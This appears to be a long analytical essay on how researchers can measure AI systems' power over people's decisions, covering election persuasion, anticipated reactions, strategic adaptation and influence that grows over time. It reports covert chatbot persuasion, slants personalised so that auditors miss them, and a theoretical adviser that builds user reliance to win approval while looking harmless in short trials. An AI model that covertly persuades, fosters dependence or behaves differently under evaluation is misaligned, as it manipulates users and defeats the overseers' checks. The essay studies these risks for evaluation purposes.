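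The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. Only about 15 percent of the adults targeted watched at least three seconds of a video. If nobody else had been affected, about half of those viewers would have had to change their vote to produce a rise of 7 or 8 points. Either people spread the message widely or the estimate is too high. Enríquez and colleagues favour the first explanation. The effects were larger where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends with each other, and they found no sign that politicians or news media had reacted to the campaign. But they did not randomize friendships, and the main result is based on about half of 128 municipalities, divided between three conditions.

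The number of groups limits any trial of this kind. Suppose that 1,000 people take part in each of 128 towns, and that 2 percent of the variation in their answers lies between towns. The variance of the estimate is then larger than in a trial of unrelated people by a factor of

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 21

so 128,000 participants give about as much information as 6,100 would if researchers randomized them individually. Adding towns helps far more than adding people in each town. This is feasible for online campaigns, as *All Eyes on Them* shows. That experiment used a sample of 698 Colombian municipalities, and its Facebook advertisements about reporting electoral irregularities reached more than 4.4 million people.

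An AI company could do something similar by having its assistant give a different kind of answer in randomly chosen towns and comparing official vote counts between those towns and the rest. Where friendships cross town boundaries, researchers can instead divide a social network into clusters with few links between them and randomize the clusters, though some influence will still spread across the remaining links.

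### Rival persuaders and substitutes

Most persuasion trials have one persuader, but a contested election has several. Suppose forecasters expect a tied vote, again with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each side has a chatbot that can move support by 3 points.

| | No chatbot against the measure | Chatbot against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot for the measure | 50% chance of passing | 2% |
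| Chatbot for the measure | 98% | 50% |

If both campaigns use their chatbots, the measure is as likely to pass as if neither did, so comparing elections before and after AI arrived would show no change. Yet each campaign has an M of about 0.48, because it would almost certainly lose if it alone stopped using its chatbot. Persuaders can therefore have power even when there is no overall effect. The example assumes that the chatbots are equally good and reach the same voters. A campaign with a better model or more users would keep an advantage.

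AI may also replace other persuasion instead of adding to it. If a campaign replaced elite debaters with the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, it would gain only the AI's 4.6-point lead over them per conversation, unless it also held more conversations.

Competition for users can have a more drastic effect. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power, the largest average change in behaviour that a firm could cause, can fall to zero with only two firms. In their model, each firm accepts people who score above a threshold, and people spend effort on raising their scores. For example, a single lender could demand a high score, and applicants would work to reach it. If two lenders offer the same loan, applicants go to whichever demands the lower score, so each lender lowers its threshold until a further cut would lose money. If one then raises its threshold, applicants use the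 other lender and nobody changes their behaviour.

This protection depends on the two services being perfect substitutes and on people choosing the better offer. A hidden political slant makes the second condition less likely to hold, because users have to notice the slant before they can leave over it. In the field experiment on basic income, covert persuasion made people only slightly less willing to keep using the assistant, so competition might limit such persuasion without eliminating it.

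Hardt and colleagues also consider a market in which people choose between several firms at random. Each firm has only a fraction of a monopoly's power, but if the firms collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. Firms that build their assistants on the same model could push people in the same direction without colluding.

### One model and many users

Whether influences cancel out depends on how closely they are correlated. Suppose that 100 assistants have equal numbers of users, and that each has an accidental slant for or against a ballot measure. Each slant moves support among that assistant's users by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. If ρ is the correlation between any two slants, the standard deviation of the shift across all users is

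√[(1 + 99ρ) / 100]

The last column assumes an expected margin of zero and the same forecasting uncertainty as before.

| How the slants are related | Typical shift in total support | Chance of passing after such a shift in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.10 points | 53% |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.71 points | 68% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 1 point | 75% |

A trial of any one assistant would find the same effect on its users in all three rows. To estimate the total, researchers also have to compare the assistants with each other.

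Real chatbots' answers can also shift over time. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a study that found that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with candidates changed. One update to a widely used model can change what all its users are told, and no single canvasser could reach that many people.

The UK's AI Security Institute is concerned in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a chatbot's bias, repeated across many users, could affect an election, because a chatbot gives one fluent answer while a search engine lists several sources. But the institute found little evidence that chatbots make people less informed. People who used them to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used a search engine. A chatbot could still slant its answers by choosing which true facts to mention.

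Uniform influence is also easier to detect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* points out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. A general slant to the left or right would affect answers on many topics, giving auditors more chances to notice it. Auditors with ordinary test accounts might never see a slant that the company personalises to each user.

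### Estimates of the effect on elections

The available estimates of AI's effect on elections are extrapolated from effects on individuals, and they depend heavily on how many people have a persuasive conversation. In an electorate of one million, a campaign that wants to gain 1 percentage point needs 10,000 votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, so those votes would cost $480,000 to $740,000, which many campaigns could afford. But few people accept an invitation to talk with a campaign's chatbot, so the campaign would run out of willing voters long before it ran out of money. Chen and colleagues' test on Meta's platforms implies an M of about 0.0004 per person invited, so inviting every voter once would gain roughly 400 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. They conclude that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale and that chatbots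 probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracies through persuasion, though the risk is likely to grow as more people use them.

The covert assistant could act without being asked, and it moved hypothetical votes on basic income by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7). The researchers note that small effects could matter in a close election. If a whole electorate moved by 1 point, the measure with an expected margin of −2 would go from a 25 to a 50 percent chance of passing. But shifts at the two ends of the interval would give chances of 4 and 96 percent. A trial can therefore show that an effect on individuals is small without being nearly precise enough to show whether it could swing a close vote.

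The assistant pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so the 1 point is also not a change in total support. A company that wanted the measure to pass would gain new votes only from people not already in favour. If those people are half the electorate, and a fifth of voters use the assistant, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 points. This raises the chance of passing only from about 25 to 27 percent.

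Larger effects are possible if voters seek advice themselves. A Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, which is about a fifth of all adults. Suppose half of that fifth, or 10 percent of voters, asked about a ballot measure, half of those leaned against it, and every chatbot argued for it as effectively as in the overt conversation about basic income. Support would rise by 0.10 × 0.5 × 21, or about 1 point.

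This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast, since it uses an immediate effect on a favourable topic. The effects of chatbots that leaned in different directions would also partly cancel out.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon expects AI persuasion to have a limited effect because attention is scarce and people discount information they disagree with. Simon is more worried that people will lose trust in elections if they believe politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if this barely happens. A trial that measures only votes would miss that effect because it wouldn't measure whether people accept the result.

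## What do trials miss when people and AI systems adapt to each other in advance?

People who distrust an election because they expect AI meddling are reacting to something that may never have happened. In 1937, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a similar pattern in government in his rule of anticipated reactions. One party predicts what another would reward or punish, and complies before the other does anything. For example, a legislature may drop a bill because it expects the president to veto it, leaving neither a bill nor a veto in the record.

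Dahl's definition has difficulty with such cases because it requires A's act to come before B's response. When B acts on a forecast, the order of events no longer shows who influenced whom, a problem Herbert Simon discussed in a 1953 article on observing and measuring political power. In work published in 1968 and 1975, the political scientist Jack Nagel tried to build the rule into a theory of power. Samuel and Zelditch (1986) explain in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* that he used expected utility, in which B weighs each possible consequence by how likely B thinks it is. How often B complies then depends on what B expects A to do, regardless of what A actually does.

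### A trial of AI screening

An invented example shows how this affects a trial. A firm has an AI screen some of the CVs it receives, and applicants know this but cannot tell which ones. Rewriting a CV to suit an AI takes an hour, which applicants value at £10. If the AI does screen the CV, the better chance of a job is worth £30 to them. Write p for the probability that an applicant gives to AI screening. Rewriting is worthwhile if

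p × £30 > £10

or whenever p is above one third.

The firm then runs a randomized trial. After each CV arrives, a coin toss decides whether the AI or a person screens it. Applicants know the odds, so p is 0.5. Rewriting is therefore worth an expected £15, and everyone does it.

| | CVs rewritten, person screens | CVs rewritten, AI screens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants expect no AI | 0% | 0% |
| Applicants expect AI half the time | 100% | 100% |

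The trial compares the two figures in the bottom row, so it gives an M of 0 for rewriting. The expectation of AI screening has an M of 1, the difference between the rows. Recruiting more applicants would only make the estimate of zero more precise, because the comparison group also rewrote their CVs for the AI. The trial can still show whether the AI picks different people for interview, but only from CVs that applicants had already changed because they expected AI screening.

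Dahl's formula can cover this case if A's act, w, is an earlier one, such as the firm's announcement that it uses AI. "A does not do w" then describes a hiring season in which applicants expect no AI, and such applicants are hard to find.

The firm in the example could also cut AI screening to 34 percent of CVs, and everyone would still rewrite theirs. Samuel and Zelditch suspect that power often works this way, and that as it becomes stable, the same resources produce more compliance while threats and penalties become rarer. They present this as an intuition that a theory should explain, not as a finding. If they are right, trials of A's individual acts may find the smallest effects where A's power is best established.

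### How people present themselves to an AI

Researchers can fill in the row that the firm's trial leaves out by randomizing what people expect. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) did this in most of the 12 studies in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which had 13,342 participants in total. They predicted that people would present themselves as more analytical to an AI, because people assume that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition.

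In one experiment, researchers told some participants that an AI would assess them, told others that a person would, and did not mention assessment to the rest. Participants then rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.85 with an AI assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.42 with no mention of assessment. AI assessment raised the rating by 0.43 points compared with no assessment, but by only 0.25 compared with human assessment. Without the group that was not told about any assessment, the researchers would have missed the part of the increase that occurs whether the assessor is an AI or a person.

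Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This probably overstates the effect, because people's answers vary between surveys, and some would pass only one of two surveys even if the assessor were the same in both. The share who would pass only under human assessment would help estimate how much of the 27 percent is ordinary variation.

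Three later experiments, each with more than 2,300 people, measured a choice with consequences. To win a place in a research pool, participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The table shows the median sum of the ranks given to the analytical attributes. This sum ranges from 10, if all four are at the top, to 26, if all four are at the bottom, so a lower number means a more analytical self-description.

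| What participants expected | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person assesses them | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An algorithm assesses them | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| An algorithm, after listing reasons why their ideas about it might be wrong | 20 | – | – |
| An algorithm, after writing why it might value emotion and intuition | – | 21 | – |
| An algorithm at first, with a person making the final decision | – | – | 19 |

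The effects are small, but the first two experiments show that they depend on what people believe the algorithm favours. The researchers removed the effect in one experiment and reversed it in the other without changing the assessor. The reversal is less surprising because the instruction almost told participants what to emphasise.

Because this influence depends on beliefs, it may not be power. Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Goergen and colleagues point out that people's assumptions about AI may be wrong. If an employer wants intuitive staff, but applicants hide their intuition because they expect an AI to mark them down for it, the use of AI has a large M but the employer gets the opposite of what it wants. To test for power in Nagel's sense, an employer could randomly choose which of two criteria to use,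 announce it, and see whether applicants' self-descriptions follow it.

### Creators who adapt to a ranking

Computer scientists call it *strategic classification* when people change what an algorithm measures about them to get a better decision, and the algorithm's designer accounts for this in advance. The lenders and loan applicants in Hardt and colleagues' model of competition are an example.

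Suppose a video platform promotes videos of at least 8 minutes because longer ones tend to be more thorough. Promotion is worth £30 to a creator, and each minute of padding costs £10 of work. Creators whose videos would run between 5 and 8 minutes then gain by padding them to 8. If the platform wants to promote only videos that would have reached 8 minutes without padding, it can raise the threshold to 11. Padding a shorter video to 11 minutes would cost its creator more than promotion is worth, but videos that would have run for 8 minutes now contain 3 minutes of padding.

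Platforms often test a new ranking on a small share of viewers. If the share is 1 percent, promotion is worth only about £0.30 to the creator, so almost nobody pads a video. The trial measures how viewers respond to existing videos and misses how the videos will change after the launch. Testing on half of all viewers would make promotion worth £15, enough to pay for a minute and a half of padding. But viewers in the comparison group would see the padded videos too, so comparing the two groups would still miss much of the effect.

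### Advice that already fits the user

AI systems can also adapt to people in advance. Dahl's chameleon copied what others were going to do, but an AI adviser can have its own goal and still ask only for what it expects people to accept.

Take two invented diet assistants whose users eat meat every day. The first has learned that users reject large changes, so it suggests one meat-free day a week, and 90 percent agree. The second suggests giving up meat, and 20 percent agree. If everyone who agrees follows the advice, and nobody would have changed otherwise, the average reductions are

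0.90 × 1 = 0.9 days a week

0.20 × 7 = 1.4 days a week

The assistant with the much lower acceptance rate has the larger effect. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the assistant predicts refusals well. By Friedrich's rule, users then have some power over the assistant, because it adjusts its advice to avoid their refusals.

Researchers can measure this influence of users on an AI by varying what the AI knows about each user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the midterms. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). Comparing each person's answers across the two settings isolates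 the effect of the remembered conversations, and repeating each question shows how much answers vary by chance.

An audit of this kind measures how users influence the answers. A trial would be needed to measure the effect of the answers on users, and its result would depend heavily on the comparison condition. A chatbot that tells people what they already think might leave their opinions unchanged, so it would appear powerless in a comparison with no chatbot. It could still have a large M compared with a chatbot that gives balanced answers, if those answers would have changed some people's minds.

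### Arguing with an AI, or distrusting it

People's expectations about AI also affect how hard they resist persuasion in a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and were more persuaded.

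Tomaino explains that people think AI has fixed views, so they see little point in arguing with it. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for their own position, which makes them harder to persuade. The AI label lost some of its advantage in persuasion when the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, or asked participants to persuade their partner. It also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would be, because the researchers changed people's motive and opportunity to argue.

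Similar experiments on other subjects have produced conflicting results about the effect of the label. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs held by 955 people. Introducing it as an expert instead of an AI made no detectable difference. But the word "expert" may itself have added credibility, and 21 percent of the people in that group suspected they were talking to an AI.

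In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that the AI label weakened persuasion about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points on a 100-point scale when participants thought they were debating an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought they were debating a human. Participants also saw the supposed AI as less neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human. These people started with beliefs similar to the rest, but they may have been harder to persuade, so excluding them from only that group could exaggerate the human label's advantage.

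Knowing that one is talking to an AI may therefore have a positive effect in a chat about exercise and a negative effect in a debate about a pandemic. So researchers cannot apply a standard correction to trials, whether they conceal the AI or disclose it.

People's reasons for listening to AI may also change. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more open to hearing opposing political views from an AI, partly because they think it is unbiased and isn't trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what happens when people have reason to doubt that neutrality. They had GPT-4.1 try to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable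 housing.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed some participants a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. A stronger version added facts and a real photograph linking Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to the other party. The researchers could do this for both Democrats and Republicans because Altman has donated to both sides.

| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
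|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Bias against the participant's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had firmly agreed with the misconception, 34.4 percent completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1 percent with the stronger one. If x is a complete reversal, the stronger warning has an M of −0.12. People who saw this warning wrote and argued more, which fits Tomaino's account of why arguing protects people from persuasion.

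The warning may have removed more than 28 percent of the AI's effect. Everyone had a conversation, so the fall of 1.20 includes any change that would have happened without one. If that change accounts for 0.20 of the fall in every group, the conversation caused a fall of 1.00, and the warning removed 34 percent of it.

Most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political leanings. Such trials therefore measure effects on a public that has not yet made up its mind about AI. If politicians attack chatbots more often, the same arguments from the same model could have less effect.

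### Ways to randomize expectations

A trial can measure the effect of people's expectations by randomizing them, but not just by asking about them. In the debates studied in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people agreed more with opponents they thought were AIs. FBK Magazine notes that the researchers could not tell whether this belief made people agree, or whether agreeing made them think they had faced an AI.

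Goergen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a survey of 1,421 real job applicants. The company had not told applicants who assessed them, but they tended to suspect an algorithm. Those who suspected it more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12. People keen to impress may both think harder about the assessor and adjust their behaviour more, whether that is a person or an algorithm.

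Randomizing beliefs solves this problem, but it often requires deception, and some participants will not believe what researchers tell them. Researchers can instead randomize a true announcement. Goergen and colleagues tried something close to this on the freelancing website Upwork. They posted two advertisements for an event planner that were identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a person would. They invited 1,861 freelancers to apply to one or the other. The 278 applicants in the final sample rated how analytical they were from 1 to 7, averaging 4.41 for the AI advertisement and 4.02 for the human one.

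The researchers alternated batches of invitations and could not guarantee random assignment. Even with perfect randomization, an advertisement that mentions AI may attract more analytical people, and part of the difference would then reflect who applied. An employer could avoid this by randomizing the announcement after people apply but before they describe themselves.

Neither design works well when people prepare once for many decisions. Suppose the applicants in the CV example send the same CV to 20 employers, each of which has an AI screen half of its applications. Rewriting is now worth

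20 × 0.5 × £30 = £300

If one employer publicly gives up AI, the value of rewriting a CV falls only to £285. This is still far more than the £10 it costs, so applicants keep rewriting and that employer sees no change in the CVs. If all 20 employers give up AI, rewriting is worth nothing and applicants stop.

To capture this effect, researchers would have to randomize whole job markets, such as cities or occupations, so that everyone in some of them had good reason to expect no AI. The number of markets would limit the precision, as the number of municipalities did in the Mexican advertising experiment. Employers would also have to keep their promise not to use AI long enough for people to believe it and change their habits. Another option is to study disclosure laws such as the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which require organisations to be open about AI assessment.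 A government could introduce such a rule in randomly chosen regions first and compare how people present themselves there and elsewhere. This would measure the effect of disclosure, but many people in the other regions might already suspect that an AI will assess them.

### Adaptation that people do not notice

The political theorist Steven Lukes argues that power can work without visible conflict, or even any act by the powerful, if it shapes what people want. People may censor themselves because they anticipate a reaction, or come to see their place in society as natural and even beneficial. They might then sincerely tell a researcher that they have not adjusted to anything.

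An experiment can detect a shift that participants have not noticed if it records what they do, as the ranking tasks used by Goergen and colleagues do. An influence that has reached everyone for years is much harder to measure. If pupils learn at school to write in a style that screening software favours, and come to see it as good writing, telling them that no AI will read their applications would not change how they write. Even a trial that removed AI from whole job markets would find no effect on their style, because they now prefer it.

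One reply to Lukes is that anyone who claims to have found such power must still say what people would otherwise have done. Observing that everyone writes in a certain way gives only one of the two probabilities in M. Without the other, any agreement could count as a sign of power, and a trial that found no effect could count as proof of how deep the power goes. Lukes recognises the problem and asks how an observer could know whether power produced people's apparent consent.

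In the writing-style example, researchers could estimate the missing probability from occupations that never adopted screening software. If the style spread just as quickly there, the software was probably not the cause. If it spread much faster where employers used the software, the claim would have some support, although the two groups of occupations may also differ in other ways.

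## Can a short trial set an upper limit on an AI system's power?

Researchers can also miss power by testing only a weak act. If they tested only Dahl's polite request to Jones, and not his threat, they would correctly report an M of zero but would be wrong to conclude that Dahl had no power over Jones.

### Exercised and available power

Dahl's intuitive definition concerns what A "can" get B to do, whereas his formula gives the effect of one act. M therefore measures the power that A exercised. The power available to A is the largest M of any act that A could choose:

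available power = maximum of M(w) over every act w open to A

A trial of one act gives a minimum for an AI system's power over human decisions, as it does for performative power. Setting an upper limit requires evidence about acts that nobody has tried.

An upper limit also depends on which acts count as open to A. A company could in principle threaten to delete its users' files, which would probably give it a large M over many small decisions. Most people who ask how persuasive a chatbot could become want to exclude such threats, but they may want to include secret instructions, lies or training for persuasion. Two researchers can disagree about a chatbot's available power simply because they counted different acts.

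### Searching for the strongest act

For a chatbot, an act combines a model, its training, its instructions and the information it has about the user. In the largest search so far, the British experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the best combination at 15.9 points. The highest of many estimates is usually highest partly by luck, so the researchers used cross-fitting, which means choosing the best combinations in one part of the data and estimating their effect in another.

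The 15.9 points are still not an upper limit. The researchers' selection method picked the most promising of several replies written under the same instruction, and they expect that picking among replies written under different instructions would work better. They also predict that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest models at the time would gain another 3.2 points. However, they cite theories of communication that put a hard psychological limit on how far people can be persuaded. Such a limit may well exist, but the theories don't give its size in points.

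Testing more instructions helps less than one might expect. Suppose that researchers draw 60 instructions at random from all those an operator might write, and none of them moves people by more than 20 points. Since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of all such instructions would. This is reassuring only if operators also choose at random. If 5 percent of instructions do exceed 20 points, an operator who tries 100 of them has a chance of

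1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

of coming across at least one.

Trials can make a stronger case for an upper limit on human persuaders. In the contest between AI and people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuasive ability varied within each group, such as laypeople or elite debaters. The highest estimate for an individual was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI, and they estimated a chance of less than 0.1 percent that another member of any group would beat the AI. This reasoning works because the next elite debater will probably resemble the 56 they recruited, but it doesn't extend to next year's AI models because researchers can't draw a random sample of them.

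### Results from different models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* shows how much a result can depend on the model. In the second of its two experiments, run in November 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 6,157 Americans to one of four models or a comparison group. They gave each model one of two instructions. One only told the model to persuade. The other told it to use facts and evidence, in the same wording that had worked best in the British experiments. The table shows M, where x is taking the AI's side on the minimum wage or on college tuition for undocumented immigrants.

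| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four under the first instruction and the smallest under the second. A safety tester who relied on the earlier research and used only the factual instruction would have ranked GPT-5 last and missed almost half its effect. The averages in the table are imprecise because the effects differed between issues and between arguing for and against. But GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in the first experiment, with much more precise estimates of 0.171 and 0.127.

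The transcripts suggest that neither instruction was the best available. GPT-5 urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, far more often under the plain instruction, and people moved further in conversations with more of this urging. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 may have urged action mainly when people already seemed convinced. Still, an instruction to urge action is an obvious next test, and we can't take 0.204 as GPT-5's maximum until someone has tried it.

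A new model can quickly exceed a limit set by testing an older one. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tuition question, support rose by about 13 percentage points. In the first experiment of the later project, in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4 points. The participants and instructions differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference, but a 15-point limit based on the earlier result would have seemed safe and turned out to be too low.

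### Influence that grows with use

Everything so far concerns the effect of a single conversation. Influence could also grow as people get used to an assistant. In Oberman's model, this means a rise in ε, the rate at which a person follows the advice. After each round, ε changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is the share of the remaining independence that the message converts into reliance. A message that flatters or encourages dependence has a high η, while a plain answer may have an η of zero.

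If δ = 0.05, η = 0.10 and a person starts at zero, ε is 0.10 after the first round and 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185 after the second.

| Rounds | ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 0.67 |

Growth stops when as much reliance fades as each message adds, at η/(η + δ) = 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67. A trial that ends after one round would measure M as 0.10, less than a sixth of the final value. It also couldn't predict that value, because a person who starts at zero has no reliance to lose, so δ doesn't affect the first round's result. The same result would lead to a limit of 1 if reliance never faded, or 0.2 if 40 percent of it faded each round.

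### Why a check at deployment misses the growth

Some AI safety researchers have proposed keeping an AI safe by letting it only answer questions. Oberman asks whether a developer could certify such a system by checking, before release, that people follow its advice no more than a certain fraction of the time. The developer would also require that no single message shift behaviour by more than the current ε, but every message meets this requirement because ε is defined as the most that one message can shift behaviour. In the example above, a developer might certify an influence of 0.10 after the first round. By the tenth, each message could shift behaviour by 0.54 without breaking the rule.

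Oberman proves that no formula based only on the certified starting level can guarantee a useful limit on the user's loss of control. For any limit short of total loss, some sufficiently patient adviser eventually exceeds it. The proof uses a case in which reliance doesn't fade. If researchers could show that reliance always fades at some minimum rate, and that no message has an η above some maximum, the model would give an upper limit of η/(η + δ). But finding the highest η of any possible message is the same search problem as finding the most persuasive instruction.

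The adviser in the model chooses answers to maximize approval. Each round, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance but lowers approval that round by 0.1 points. People who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more, so each unit of ε adds 1 point of approval in every later round. Oberman sets η at 0.01 and δ at zero, and weights each round at 95 percent of the one before. After a fixed number of rounds, the operator wipes the system's memory, which returns ε to zero.

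Building reliance in the first round of a session raises approval by 0.01 in each later round. In sessions of 15 and 16 rounds, this is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.102

Because the cost is 0.1, the best policy builds reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones. The change at this threshold is tiny, since one reliance-building message raises ε by only 0.01. Without memory wipes, Oberman's formulas imply that the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds and bring ε to about 0.47. An AI optimised for short sessions could therefore behave perfectly in a short trial, but the result would be no evidence about an AI optimised for long relationships.

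Oberman calls the equation for ε a caricature, and its parameters are not estimates from data. The model leaves out several things that could make the growth slower or faster:

- People either follow the advice or act as they would have anyway. They never use it to form a different plan of their own.
- The quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, students who saw the correct answers became much less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong.
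- One number covers every subject, though someone may trust an assistant about recipes and not about money.
- The person's goals and unaided abilities stay the same.

In the model, a single early measurement can't rule out later growth in influence. Longer studies are needed to find out whether influence does grow, and how fast.

### Evidence from longer studies

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalisation strengthens an AI's influence over time. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile from a survey.

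People's ratings of how readily they would take the advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, or roughly 0.3 from the first day to the fifth. Personalisation did not cause this increase. Participants with personalised models were less receptive on the first day, and those whose model had the survey profile then partly caught up. The model with summaries had none to use on the first day, so the researchers suspect that its instructions on how to personalise put people off. At the end, participants also judged a set of suggestions from the AI, and the three groups accepted about the same number of impossible ones.

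Oberman's model would predict the rise in receptiveness, but the trial is only weak evidence for the model. All three groups used an AI every day, so random assignment doesn't show what caused the change. The topics also differed from day to day, people got used to the questions, and about a tenth of those who started dropped out. The ratings measure how people felt about the advice, not whether they followed it.

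Other studies have found similar small increases. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent over four weeks, while participants got no better at spotting misinformation on their own. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI on a scale from 5 to 20. They averaged 6.01 at first and 6.87 more than a year later, so most still felt barely dependent. AI products also improved in that time, which could explain some of the increase.

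*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest to randomizing η. In trials with 3,534 people, the researchers varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people's desire to keep using the relationship-seeking AI became less tied to how much they enjoyed it, a pattern also seen in addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment. These results support the idea that an AI's style can build attachment, but wanting to talk to an AI is different from doing what it suggests.

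The flat weekly estimates in the basic income experiment are weak evidence against growing influence, because the average participant encountered the argument only about once. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale during the four weeks before the main experiment. The covert persuasion later appeared to work better on people who trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations, versus 0.021 for others), but the difference could easily be chance.

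### Loss of unaided skill

M can also grow because people become less able to manage without the AI. This would lower the second probability in Dahl's formula, even if the first stayed the same.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found such a drop after less than 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone.

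That first experiment exaggerated the difference. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed many weak participants from the comparison group but few from the group that could copy answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people, decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent for people who had used the AI against 77 percent for the comparison group, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. People who had used the AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

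Suppose people solve 90 percent of such problems with AI help. If x is solving one, the AI's M is 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13 for people who have practised alone and 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19 for those who have just relied on it. The AI is the same in both cases, but withdrawing it would lower the success rate more for the second group. Nobody knows whether the loss lasts, since the researchers tested people immediately. The AI group had also practised less, so they may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill.

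Evidence from working life is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI help. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The review calls the finding contested, which seems right, because the study was not randomized, covered only 19 doctors, and compared two periods whose patients differed in ways that affect detection.

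### Designing a trial that could detect growth

No study described here randomly varied how long people had used an assistant and then measured how much its advice changed their decisions. A trial could do this by giving half the participants an assistant for three months and the other half none. Everyone would then use the same assistant for one test decision, and a coin toss would determine what it recommends. The figures below are invented.

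| | Choose x when advised to | Choose x when advised against | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of use | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| New to the assistant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

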